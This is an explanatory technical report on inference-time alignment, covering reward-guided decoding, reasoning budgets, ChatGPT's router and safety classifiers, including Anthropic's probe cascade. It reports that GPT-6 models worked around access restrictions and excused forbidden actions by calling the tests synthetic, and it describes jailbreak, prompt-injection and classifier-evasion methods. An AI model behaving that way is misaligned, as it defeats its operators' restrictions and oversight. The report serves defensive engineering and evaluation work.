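Guidance looks better when the reward model is much smaller than the model it guides. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model in 24 minutes to reduce false descriptions of images. Using it raised the time per reply from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.9 to 4.2 seconds on a 27.5-billion-parameter one. A method in which a second model criticises complete answers took 7.9 and 23.5 seconds on the same two models. Guidance cut the share of captions that mentioned absent objects from 37% to 10.5% on the smaller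 model and from 41% to 12.5% on the larger. If the shop's steps grew by the same 8–17%, its replies would take 6.9 to 7.5 seconds.

### What an unfinished reply is worth

Token-level guidance also has to score unfinished text. Ordinary reward models are trained on complete replies, so their scores for half a sentence can be arbitrary. Researchers disagree about what a score for unfinished text should measure.

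Controlled decoding estimates the average reward of the replies that the original model would write from a given opening. Rashid and colleagues object that this can steer the model away from the best reply. In their example, one opening leads equally often to a reply worth 6 and a reply worth −6, and another always leads to a reply worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding ranks the second opening higher, even though the best reply starts with the first. FaRMA instead learns the value of the best possible continuation, so it ranks the first opening higher.

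The right choice depends on how strongly the rest of the reply will follow the reward. For the exact solution π∗, the value of an opening is

V = (1/w) · log E[exp(w · r)]

where the average is over the original model's continuations. Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *SPECS*, use this definition in their theoretical analysis. With w = 1, the risky opening is worth 5.3 and wins. With w = 0.1, it is worth 1.7 and loses. As w grows, V approaches FaRMA's maximum, and as w shrinks, it approaches the average. A team worried about harmful replies has reason to prefer the average, since a bet on the best continuation goes badly if later guidance fails to find it.

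Experiments disagree on how controlled decoding compares with other token-level methods. It had the lowest reward of the guided methods on the Reddit posts, but it was the strongest token-level method in the 2026 tests by Chittepu and colleagues, which didn't include FaRMA. Those tests used 1,024 prompts, many designed to provoke harmful answers, and separate models to grade helpfulness and harm. All three token-level methods made Llama-3.2-3B less harmful but also less helpful than it was without guidance. Best-of-20 gave a better balance, and safety training gave the best. When GPT-4o-mini graded the replies instead, controlled decoding did considerably better, but safety training still did better than it.

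To balance the two goals, the same paper replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is a predicted harm score, and uses the smallest penalty λ that keeps average harm on a set of test prompts below a chosen limit. With best-of-N, this λ corresponds to the exact optimum under the limit, but with token-level guidance it is only a heuristic, because guiding one token at a time doesn't reproduce π∗.

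### Scoring blocks of text

A server can also apply the reward to blocks, such as sentences or runs of 25 tokens, instead of single tokens. It generates several versions of the next block, scores them, keeps one and continues from there. The reward model then runs far less often. For a 300-token reply, scoring ten candidates per token takes 3,000 evaluations, while scoring four candidates for each of twelve 25-token blocks takes 48. But the language model has to generate 1,200 tokens instead of 300.

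CARDS, in the table above, resamples each block of tokens until its score is high enough. It called the reward model 33 times per reply but the language model 305 times, and its total time was between those of FaRMA and ARGS. A stricter score threshold would have made it slower.

Replies can still stream, but the text arrives one block at a time. Waiting for the first 25-token block would use up the shop's whole reserve of time before the first token, just as choosing a candidate after 25 tokens would. Later blocks would appear about every half second if the server had capacity for the extra candidates. But with four candidates for each of 32 replies, the server would have 128 sequences in progress, and each token would take 44 milliseconds.

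### Drafting with a small model

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the model's behaviour. A small model drafts tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, using the server's spare arithmetic capacity. The time saved can make a slower method practical.

The acceptance rule ensures that the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own. Let q(t) be the small model's probability for a drafted token t, and p(t) the large model's. The server keeps the token with probability

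min(1, p(t)/q(t))

If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q), so the replacement is always a token that the small model proposes too rarely. Token t enters the reply through acceptance with probability min(p(t), q(t)) and through replacement with probability max(0, p(t) − q(t)), which add up to p(t).

For example, the small model might give "refund" 60% and "return" 40%, while the large model gives each 50%. The server always keeps a drafted "return" and keeps a drafted "refund" five times in six. It replaces the other "refund" drafts, 10% of all cases, with "return", so each word ends up with 50%.

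If the server accepts the whole draft, the same pass also supplies the next token. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, a pass produces an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4 tokens.

On a busy server, other customers' requests already use the spare arithmetic capacity. The table uses the shop's formula of 12 milliseconds plus 0.25 milliseconds per sequence, counting each of the five positions in a check as a sequence. It also uses an assumed drafting time of 4 milliseconds.

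| Replies in progress | Normal time per token | With speculative decoding | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.25 ms | 5.1 ms | 2.4 |
| 8 | 14 ms | 7.7 ms | 1.8 |
| 32 | 20 ms | 16.7 ms | 1.2 |
| 64 | 28 ms | 28.6 ms | 0.98 |
| 128 | 44 ms | 52.4 ms | 0.84 |

The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because tokens of the same reply share one cache, but the pattern is real. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, cite tests in which EAGLE-2, an advanced form of speculative decoding, cut throughput by up to 50% at large batch sizes. An operator can switch drafting off when traffic is heavy, but a product that relies on drafting to meet its response-time limit would then miss that limit.

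### Combining drafts with reward guidance

Combining speculative decoding with token-level guidance doesn't keep the full benefit of both. The check on drafted tokens has to use the guided probabilities, so the reward model must score every drafted position. The server also rejects more drafts, because the small model drafts without accounting for the reward. Two methods avoid these problems by drafting whole steps of a solution and giving up the exact acceptance rule.

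In Guided Speculative Inference, the small model writes n versions of the next reasoning step. Each version gets an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = r + (1/w) · log(π_large/π_small)

The second term corrects for the fact that the small model wrote the step. The experiments used w = 20 and rewards between 0 and 1, so a step's score drops by 0.12 if the large model assigns it a tenth of the probability that the small model does. The server picks a version at random, strongly favouring high scores. If the chosen version scores below 0.5, the large model writes n new versions and the server picks from those.

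The reported time saving of up to 28% is relative to soft best-of-n with the large model. In that baseline, the large model writes all n versions of every step and the server picks one with probability proportional to exp(w · r). The biggest saving was with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and n = 4, where the time per problem fell from about 20.7 seconds to 15. With n = 16, accuracy was about 3% lower than the baseline's. Each model ran on its own GPU, so the faster method used three GPUs instead of the baseline's two. Geuter and colleagues didn't compare it with ordinary speculative decoding added to the baseline, arguing that speculative decoding handles large batches badly.

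SPECS starts with the large model and switches to the small one when a partial solution's reward passes a threshold. It does this because, on maths problems, the small model could finish a solution that had a high reward after eight steps almost as reliably as the large model could, but it almost never rescued one with a low reward.

SPECS reportedly takes up to about 18% less time than beam search with the large model and the same reward model. With Qwen models, on one set of competition problems with 16 candidates per step, SPECS matched the baseline's accuracy of 68.3% and cut the time from 35 seconds to 28.8. With Llama models, SPECS was slower than the baseline in all nine comparisons, by 4% to 47%. The large Llama model still wrote 78–98% of the steps, so drafting saved too little time to offset the added checks.

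Cemri et al. and Geuter et al. tested their methods on maths and science questions, using reward models trained to judge individual reasoning steps. A support assistant would need a reward model that can judge a paragraph of a customer-service reply before the rest is written. Both methods are faster than their baselines but much slower than generating one reply without guidance.

### Running these methods in a product

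All rules that combine two models' token scores assume that the models divide text into the same tokens. Models from one family usually do, which is why the drafting experiments paired Qwen with Qwen and Llama with Llama. Chen and colleagues handle mismatched vocabularies by converting the reward model's top tokens to text and finding the corresponding tokens in the main model's vocabulary. The match is approximate, since a single token in one model may correspond to two or three in the other. Scoring whole blocks makes the problem easier, because a reward model can score a finished sentence whatever tokens produced it.

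Requests in the same batch may also need different settings. Temperature, top-p and min-p are easy to vary, because they act separately on each request's probabilities. With steering, the software has to track which vector belongs to which request. Steering the prompt also changes its keys and values, so steered and unsteered requests can't share a cached prompt. Reward-model guidance can slow down requests that don't use it. If one reply in a batch of 32 waits 8 milliseconds for its scores at every step, the other 31 wait too, unless the server runs guided requests separately.

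Serving programs generally offer the common sampling rules as settings, and many support speculative decoding. Using a reward model inside the decoding loop usually requires custom code, and small choices in that code affect the results. Geuter and colleagues found that vLLM sometimes ran faster when they fed it a large batch in pieces.

A company that buys tokens through an API has fewer options. It can usually set the temperature, but it can't access the model's internal values, and the provider may return only a few of the top probabilities or none. Even if the company could see all the probabilities, using a reward model on its own servers would require a network round trip for every token. At 20 milliseconds each, those trips would add 6 seconds to a 300-token reply.

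## Deciding how much the model reasons before answering

A company that buys tokens through an API can't change the decoding loop, but it can usually choose how much the model reasons. Reasoning tokens are those the model generates to think before its visible answer. Each one takes a decoding step, like any other token, so if the shop's assistant writes 1,000 of them at 50 tokens per second, the first visible token arrives after 20.5 seconds instead of 0.5, and the reply is complete after 26.5.

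Providers generally charge for reasoning tokens as output tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5 at the standard price, a thousand of the shop's replies would then cost $34 instead of $14. On the shop's own machine, each request would stay in the batch four times as long, cutting capacity from 4.9 requests per second to 1.2.

### Why reasoning can make a reply safer

When a model answers without reasoning, its first token is already part of the answer. Suppose a customer gives an order number and asks the shop to send the parcel to a new address. A model that opens with "Of course" will probably go on to change the address. If the model reasons first, it can check for the proof of identity that address changes require, find that the customer hasn't given any, and discard its first draft before the customer sees it.

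In *Deliberative Alignment*, published in December 2024, OpenAI trained models to reason about safety rules before answering. A reasoning model received prompts together with the relevant rules and wrote out its reasoning about how they applied. A second model, also given the rules, selected the best examples. The researchers then removed the rules from the prompts and trained on these examples, so that the model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. They followed this with reinforcement learning, in which a judge scored the answers against the rules.

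In the paper's main example, a user sends an encoded request for untraceable ways to pay for an adult website. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recognises the trick, works through the policy and refuses. OpenAI's o1, trained with this method, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) better than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differed in more than reasoning, so the researchers also varied how long o1 reasoned. Longer reasoning improved its resistance to jailbreaks and its handling of sensitive advice. Scores on the other safety tests stayed roughly flat, perhaps because those tests were easier.

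A month later, OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* tested o1-preview and o1-mini against a range of attacks, including instructions hidden in web pages. As the models reasoned longer, the share of successful attacks often fell towards zero, although nobody had trained the models against those attacks. But longer reasoning didn't reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could look for a version of the request that the model would judge acceptable. Some attacks made the model reason less, and others made it reason at length to no benefit, which in a live product would also waste the operator's time and money.

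OpenAI has since replaced these models several times, but it still credits reasoning with helping its models follow policies and resist attempts to bypass them (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

More thinking time gives a model more chances to find the right rule, but also to find an excuse for breaking it. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from October, measures whether models obey access restrictions. According to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, GPT-6 Sol worked around the restrictions in 28% of cases and the lighter GPT-6 Luna in 15.9%. Both did better than their predecessors. But OpenAI noted that the models increasingly recognised tests, and often justified forbidden actions on the grounds that the environment was synthetic. Most commonly, they mistook a legitimate restriction for an attacker's instruction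 and ignored it.

### Fast and reasoning variants compared

OpenAI has released several recent models in two variants, a fast one called Instant and a reasoning one called Thinking, and runs much the same safety tests on both. The table combines scores from the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May. Each score is the share of replies that passed.

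| Test | 5.2 Instant | 5.2 Thinking | 5.5 Instant | 5.5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.9% | 97.5% | 93.4% | 97.9% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 94.7% | 99.3% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Extremism | 98.1% | 100% | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| Gore | 76.6% | 87.7% | 70.3% | 84.6% |
| Sexual content | 94.0% | 94.0% | 80.6% | 92.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.8% | 94.8% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
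| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 93.6% | 96.1% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 97.6% | 95.5% | 91.3% | 93.7% |
| Mental health, simulated users | 100% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 99.2% | 95.3% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Malicious instructions in connected apps | 99.2% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

The reasoning variant is usually better at withholding prohibited content. GPT-5.5's reasoning variant failed 0.7% of the tests on nonviolent wrongdoing, while Instant failed 4.3%. In the fixed self-harm conversations, the reasoning variant failed 4.1% and Instant failed 12.2%.

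Results are less consistent in longer conversations, where simulated users put pressure on the model over many turns. GPT-5.2 Instant beat its reasoning counterpart on all three of these tests, while GPT-5.5 Instant did better only on mental health. In both generations, the Instant variant was also more resistant to prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads through a tool, such as an email.

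The version of a model can affect its safety far more than whether it reasons before answering. GPT-5.1 Instant resisted 56.1% of the prompt injections, the slower GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 64.9%, and GPT-5.2 Instant resisted 99.2%. A team can therefore sometimes train a fast model to be as safe as a slower one. Newer versions can also do worse, though. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, but considers that result provisional.

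These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 Instant with reasoning on but set to low effort, and even at the highest effort it scores below GPT-5.5 Thinking on cybersecurity tests. The two variants therefore differ in ability as well as thinking time. OpenAI also chose prompts that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It ran the tests separately, and gaps of a point or two may be noise.

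The reasoning variant also gives better health advice. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 56.5 out of 100 and Instant scored 51.4, after an adjustment for length. The gap was wider on the version for clinicians, where they scored 51.8 and 38.4. A longer wait would be easier to justify for a pharmacy's chatbot than for the shop's assistant, which mostly answers questions about parcels.

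### The ChatGPT router

OpenAI has tried several ways of deciding which ChatGPT users wait for reasoning. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, software that sent each query to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Some users objected within days, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

The router greatly increased the use of reasoning, which very few free users had chosen on their own. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that reasoning use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

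In September 2025, OpenAI began testing routing for safety as well as difficulty. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that sensitive and emotional conversations might switch partway through to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them. The system decided separately for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Turley was responding to strong reactions from users of the older GPT-4o.

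OpenAI soon stopped sending these conversations to a reasoning model. On 3 October, it updated GPT-5 Instant and said the model now handled signs of acute distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. From then on, OpenAI would send these conversations to Instant so that users got help more quickly, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). The company also published *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the updated model with the August version and introduces tests for mental health and emotional reliance.

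On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice".

*OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (WIRED, 2025) first reported the rollback. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, and blamed the minutes that reasoning models can take to answer complex questions. The Decoder suggests that the cost of serving reasoning models was another factor, which is plausible, but OpenAI didn't give it as a reason.

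OpenAI also said that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety tests. The Decoder reported more carefully that it scored as well as or better than reasoning models on most of them. The figures in the table, which come from later test runs, support this for long sensitive conversations and prompt injection but not for most kinds of prohibited content. The Decoder probably overstates the change when it describes the rollback as the removal of a safety feature, because OpenAI had been sending conversations about acute distress to Instant since October. The bigger loss for free users was automatic reasoning on difficult questions.

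OpenAI's later decisions fit the claim that people dislike waiting, though they don't confirm the drop in daily use. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the thinking time of two GPT-5.2 settings, saying users preferred faster responses. It shortened one of them again in February. The January change also cut the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI didn't restore it until 4 February. Any company that relies on a provider's reasoning setting should log how many reasoning tokens it gets, because that number can change under the same label.

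Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, which OpenAI made optional in March 2026. Since June, the option has let Instant switch to a "Medium" level of reasoning. Free and Go users got a Think button in August. In October, OpenAI began to move them to GPT-6 Luna, which scored 0.734 on a test of emotional reliance among under-18s, down from 0.927 for the model it replaced, as 华尔街见闻 reports. Even if a fast model is safe enough to justify dropping a router, its successor may not be, so a team has to repeat the comparison with each new version.

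Some paying customers are also getting less access to reasoning. From December 2026, advanced reasoning in ChatGPT shares one usage allowance with OpenAI's Work agent and its programming tool Codex, according to ifanr's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026). The change does not affect instant chat.

### Limiting the amount of reasoning

The shop can also choose an amount of reasoning between none and 1,000 tokens. The table shows such amounts for the same assistant at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The last column applies if the shop runs its own machine.

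| Reasoning tokens | First visible token | Reply complete | Cost of 1,000 replies | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | $14.00 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 1.0 s | 7.0 s | $14.50 | 4.6 |
| 75 | 2.0 s | 8.0 s | $15.50 | 4.0 |
| 175 | 4.0 s | 10.0 s | $17.50 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 s | 26.5 s | $34.00 | 1.2 |

Only the 25-token row fits within the half-second reserved for slow requests. Twenty-five tokens is about one sentence, enough to note that an address change needs proof of identity but not to weigh a complicated complaint. The text-chat user study described earlier suggests that customers might tolerate a 4-second wait, which would allow 175 tokens. The typical reply would then finish right at the 10-second limit, so the shop would have to relax that limit too.

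The simplest control is an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which the company sends with each request. The provider has trained the model to reason for longer at higher settings. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) covers tuning this setting to manage time and cost. The setting doesn't cap tokens, so a hard question at low effort can take longer than an easy one at high effort. A setting with an acceptable average response time may therefore still miss a 99th-percentile limit.

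A token cap sets a maximum on either the whole output or the reasoning alone, and the company needs to know which. If it covers the whole output, the model can use all the tokens on reasoning and return an empty reply. If it covers only the reasoning, the server can insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model answers from what it has worked out so far. This can undermine safety if the model solves the problem before checking the rules, because the cap cuts off the check. A team that uses a cap should instruct or train the model to consider the rules first, and review separately the replies where the cap took effect.

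Early stopping ends the reasoning when more of it seems unlikely to change the answer. For example, software can prompt the model for a provisional decision every 50 tokens and stop the reasoning once two in a row match. This works for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a refund, but it is harder to tell when a written explanation has stopped improving. The extra prompts also take time, which could cancel out the time saved when the reasoning is short.

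ChatGPT has an "Answer now" button that lets users stop the model's reasoning. The Decoder argues that anyone who wants a good answer should avoid it. The button also creates a safety problem, because someone seeking a harmful reply has a reason to cut the reasoning short. If a product relies on reasoning to catch misuse, the button shouldn't let users skip that check.

Longer answers also add tokens. On the clinicians' version of HealthBench, Luna's average answer grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289 between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, 华尔街见闻 reports. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 590 more tokens, or 12 seconds at the shop's speed. Asking for shorter answers could offset some of the time reasoning adds to the complete reply, but not the time it adds before the first word.

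### Routing only some requests

Routing keeps most replies fast but can break a percentile limit. If the shop sends 7% of requests to a model that reasons for 1,000 tokens, the average wait for the first visible token is only 1.9 seconds, but 7% of customers wait more than 20 seconds when the limit allows only 1%. The shop can route less than 1% of its traffic or set a separate limit for routed requests. Setting a separate limit is more honest, provided the team reports both.

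False alarms use up most of that 1%. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 messages are sensitive, such as a report that a product has injured someone. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others sends 45 sensitive and 199 ordinary messages to the reasoning model. That is 2.4% of all messages, and four out of five customers who wait gain little. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the shop would route about 95 messages, just under 1%.

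Whether those 45 customers benefit depends on the kind of risk. On the fixed self-harm conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant failed 12.2% of the time and Thinking 4.1%. Routing 90% of such conversations to Thinking would lower the failure rate to about 4.9%. Doing the same for prompt injection would raise the failure rate from 0.8% to 3.4%, because Thinking did worse on that test. Sending everything risky to the reasoning model would therefore make the product slower and less safe against some attacks.

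Switching models mid-conversation adds delay because the new model can't use the old one's KV cache and has to process the whole conversation again. Using one model at different effort levels can avoid some of this work. Newer fast models also make part of the router's decision. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI introduced light reasoning on tougher questions in GPT-5.1 Instant.

Routing can also make easy requests faster. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has had a "Fast answers" feature for common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. The shop could do the same for questions about opening hours and delivery charges. This would free some server capacity for harder requests, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for requests that need reasoning.

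### Showing progress during the wait

A product can also show the user something while the model reasons. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to present a plan at the start, so the user can correct a misunderstanding before the model spends a minute on it. GPT-6 can show part of an answer while it continues to think or use tools. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI says GPT-6 Instant starts answering questions that need a web search 44% sooner on average than its predecessor.

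None of this makes the complete reply arrive sooner, so it doesn't help a program that needs the whole answer. It can also make a response-time test meaningless. If the assistant displays "Checking your order" after half a second, it meets a 2-second limit on the first visible token even if the customer learns nothing for another 20 seconds. The team should instead measure the time to the first useful part of the answer.

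Partial answers also give up some of the safety benefit, because the model can't revise text that the customer has already read. If the assistant writes "Yes, you can return this" and then finds an exception for opened cosmetics, it has to contradict itself. If it has already given dangerous instructions, a correction comes too late. The shop could show the order's status straight away, since that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and hold back the refund decision until the model finishes reasoning.

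## Checking inputs and outputs without delaying the reply

A model that reasons carefully can still write something dangerous, so many products add a safety classifier, a separate model that judges whether to block a prompt or a reply. The delay it adds for the user depends on both its speed and when it runs. In the shop's case, the same 100-millisecond check can delay the first word by six seconds or not at all.

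### Where a check can run

Suppose the shop's classifier has 8 billion parameters and reads each 2,000-token prompt. At two operations per parameter per token, each check takes about 100 milliseconds on an A100 GPU running at peak speed. At 4.9 requests per second, the checks keep that GPU busy about half the time.

If the server waits for the prompt check to finish before starting the main model, the first token arrives after 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5, and the full reply after 6.6 seconds instead of 6.5. The shop's budget allows 250 milliseconds for the gateway and prompt checks, so the added delay fits if the slowest checks also stay within that limit.

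The server can also start the check and the main model together, and hold back the first token until the verdict arrives. If the model alone needs T seconds to produce its first token and the check needs c seconds, the wait for the first token is

T + c if the check runs first, or max(T, c) if it runs alongside

With T = 0.5 and c = 0.1, running the check alongside the model adds no delay. A 0.7-second check would delay the first token by only 0.2 seconds. It wouldn't delay the complete reply, because the model keeps writing during the wait and the server can release the held tokens together. Running a 0.1-second check alongside the model saves an agent 2 seconds over 20 calls, but the agent must still wait for the check's result before it sends an email or issues a refund.

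Running the classifier alongside the main model wastes the main model's work on any prompt the classifier blocks. This hardly matters if the classifier blocks one prompt in a thousand, but a large number of malicious requests would take capacity away from customers. The classifier also needs its own hardware, because using the main model's GPUs to read the prompts for the check would slow down replies already under way.

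A harmless-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful reply, so many products check the reply too. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to check text as it streams. In synchronous mode, the default, the server holds each chunk of text until the scan finishes. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately and scans in the background, so when it finds a problem it can block only later chunks. A product can also check the finished reply before showing any of it, or check it after delivery.

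The table assumes that every check takes 100 milliseconds and that chunks are 20 tokens long.

| What the classifier checks, and when | First text | Reply complete | What the user may see before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, before generation | 0.6 s | 6.6 s | Nothing |
| Prompt, alongside generation | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | Nothing |
| Each chunk, held until checked | 1.0 s | 6.6 s | Earlier chunks that passed |
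| Each chunk, shown at once | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | About 25 tokens of the harmful passage |
| Finished reply, before delivery | 6.6 s | 6.6 s | Nothing |
| Finished reply, after delivery | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | The whole reply |

Holding the reply in chunks delays the first text because the model must fill a chunk before the check can start. A 20-token chunk uses 0.48 seconds of the half-second that the shop keeps in reserve. With 50-token chunks the first text appears after 1.6 seconds, and with 100-token chunks after 2.6 seconds, which misses the 2-second limit even on a typical request. Later chunks add no further delay if they have at least five tokens, because the server checks one chunk while the model writes the next. Below five tokens, the model fills chunks faster than the classifier can check them.

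Faster generation makes checking a stream harder. At 750 tokens per second, the model fills a 20-token chunk in 27 milliseconds, so the server has to run about four checks at once or use larger chunks. If the server shows chunks immediately, the user can receive 95 tokens of a harmful passage before the server blocks it, compared with 25 at a slower speed.

### Sending only suspicious cases to the larger classifier

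A cascade runs a cheap classifier on every request and sends only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If the two cost c1 and c2 per request and the cheap one escalates a share p, the average cost is

c1 + p·c2

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic in which the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger second one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier's compute, c2, is set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that average, so reducing its compute saves more than escalating less traffic.

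The formula also gives the average delay if c1 and c2 are times and the stages run one after the other. Suppose the shop's first stage takes 5 milliseconds, its second takes 300, and it escalates 5.5% of requests. The average delay is 21.5 milliseconds, but 5.5% of requests take 305 milliseconds, so the 99th percentile is slightly worse than with the larger classifier alone. It would improve only if the first stage escalated fewer than 1% of requests. Alternatively, the shop could run the whole cascade alongside the main model, since 305 milliseconds fits within the half-second before the first token.

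A cascade can't catch anything that its first stage lets through. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful cases it sees, the cascade as a whole catches about 90%. Operators therefore usually give the first stage a low threshold for flagging. A false alarm there uses some extra computation, but the user gets a refusal only if the second stage agrees.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two generations of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, from January 2025. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content that other language models use to generate training examples. If the rules change, the developers can generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

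One classifier read the prompt. Another read the reply and estimated after every token whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the server stopped the stream. In automated tests with requests about chemical weapons, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

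Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They based this on the prices of the tokens each model would process, using conversations with an average prompt of 19,323 tokens and an average reply of 607. The prompt made up about 97% of the text the classifiers had to read, so the percentage added to the cost would be different for a product with much shorter prompts.

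Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to reply in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that checked only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to defeat but used 50% more computation. They then built the cascade described above, and in January 2026 published a version whose first stage is an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal values.

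| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last row describes the version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it processed live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the full system would have blocked 0.05% of queries. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the compute formula gives 0.055·c2, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, which matches the ratio in the table. The earlier cascade's saving over the exchange classifier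 came largely from a newer, more efficient model, which cut compute to a third before the team added a first stage.

The 3.5% is a share of the previous classifiers' computation, not the main model's. If those classifiers added 23.7% to the main model's computation, the new system adds about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older system for their comparison.

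The evidence on overhead is stronger than the evidence on safety. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the newest version, and found one serious vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7. The drop is encouraging, but it is small enough to be luck, and the ranking of the three newer systems rests on one, two and five discoveries. Experts outside the paid programme found general ways around the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

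These percentages measure computation, not delay. A system that uses very little extra computation can still make some users wait if the stream pauses whenever the probe escalates. If the second stage takes 300 milliseconds, the shop could pause 5.5% of its replies for that long, or it could keep streaming during the review and risk showing the customer 15 more tokens of a harmful reply.

### How the probe works

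As the main model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list ψ, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results:

z = W·ψ + b

A positive score z means the text is more likely harmful than not. The function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the score into the probability that the text is harmful, so a score of 2 means 88%.

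The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already interpreted the text. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many, because it has to interpret the text from scratch. If the shop's 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers of 8,192 activations, a probe would add about 0.001% to its computation. Software that copies the activations out inefficiently could still slow the server down, as happened in one of the steering experiments, so the shop should time it. A company that buys tokens through an API can't add its own probe.

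Scores for single tokens are noisy. One alarming word in a chemistry lesson could stop the reply, so during training Anthropic averages the score over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.25 and the reply continues. In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window:

new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old average

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The server then needs to store only one number per reply. Smoothing also delays detection. If the scores jump from −4 to 4 when the text turns harmful, the 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach zero, or 160 milliseconds at the shop's speed.

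The training examples pose another problem, because their labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation may open with a polite greeting, and so may a harmless one. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling the greeting harmless in the first conversation, and push its estimate for greetings towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the penalty at each token t by

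w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Here z̄_t is the smoothed score, and τ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The total loss is the weighted sum of the usual penalties for wrong predictions, so it depends mainly on the points where the probe's smoothed score for harm is highest.

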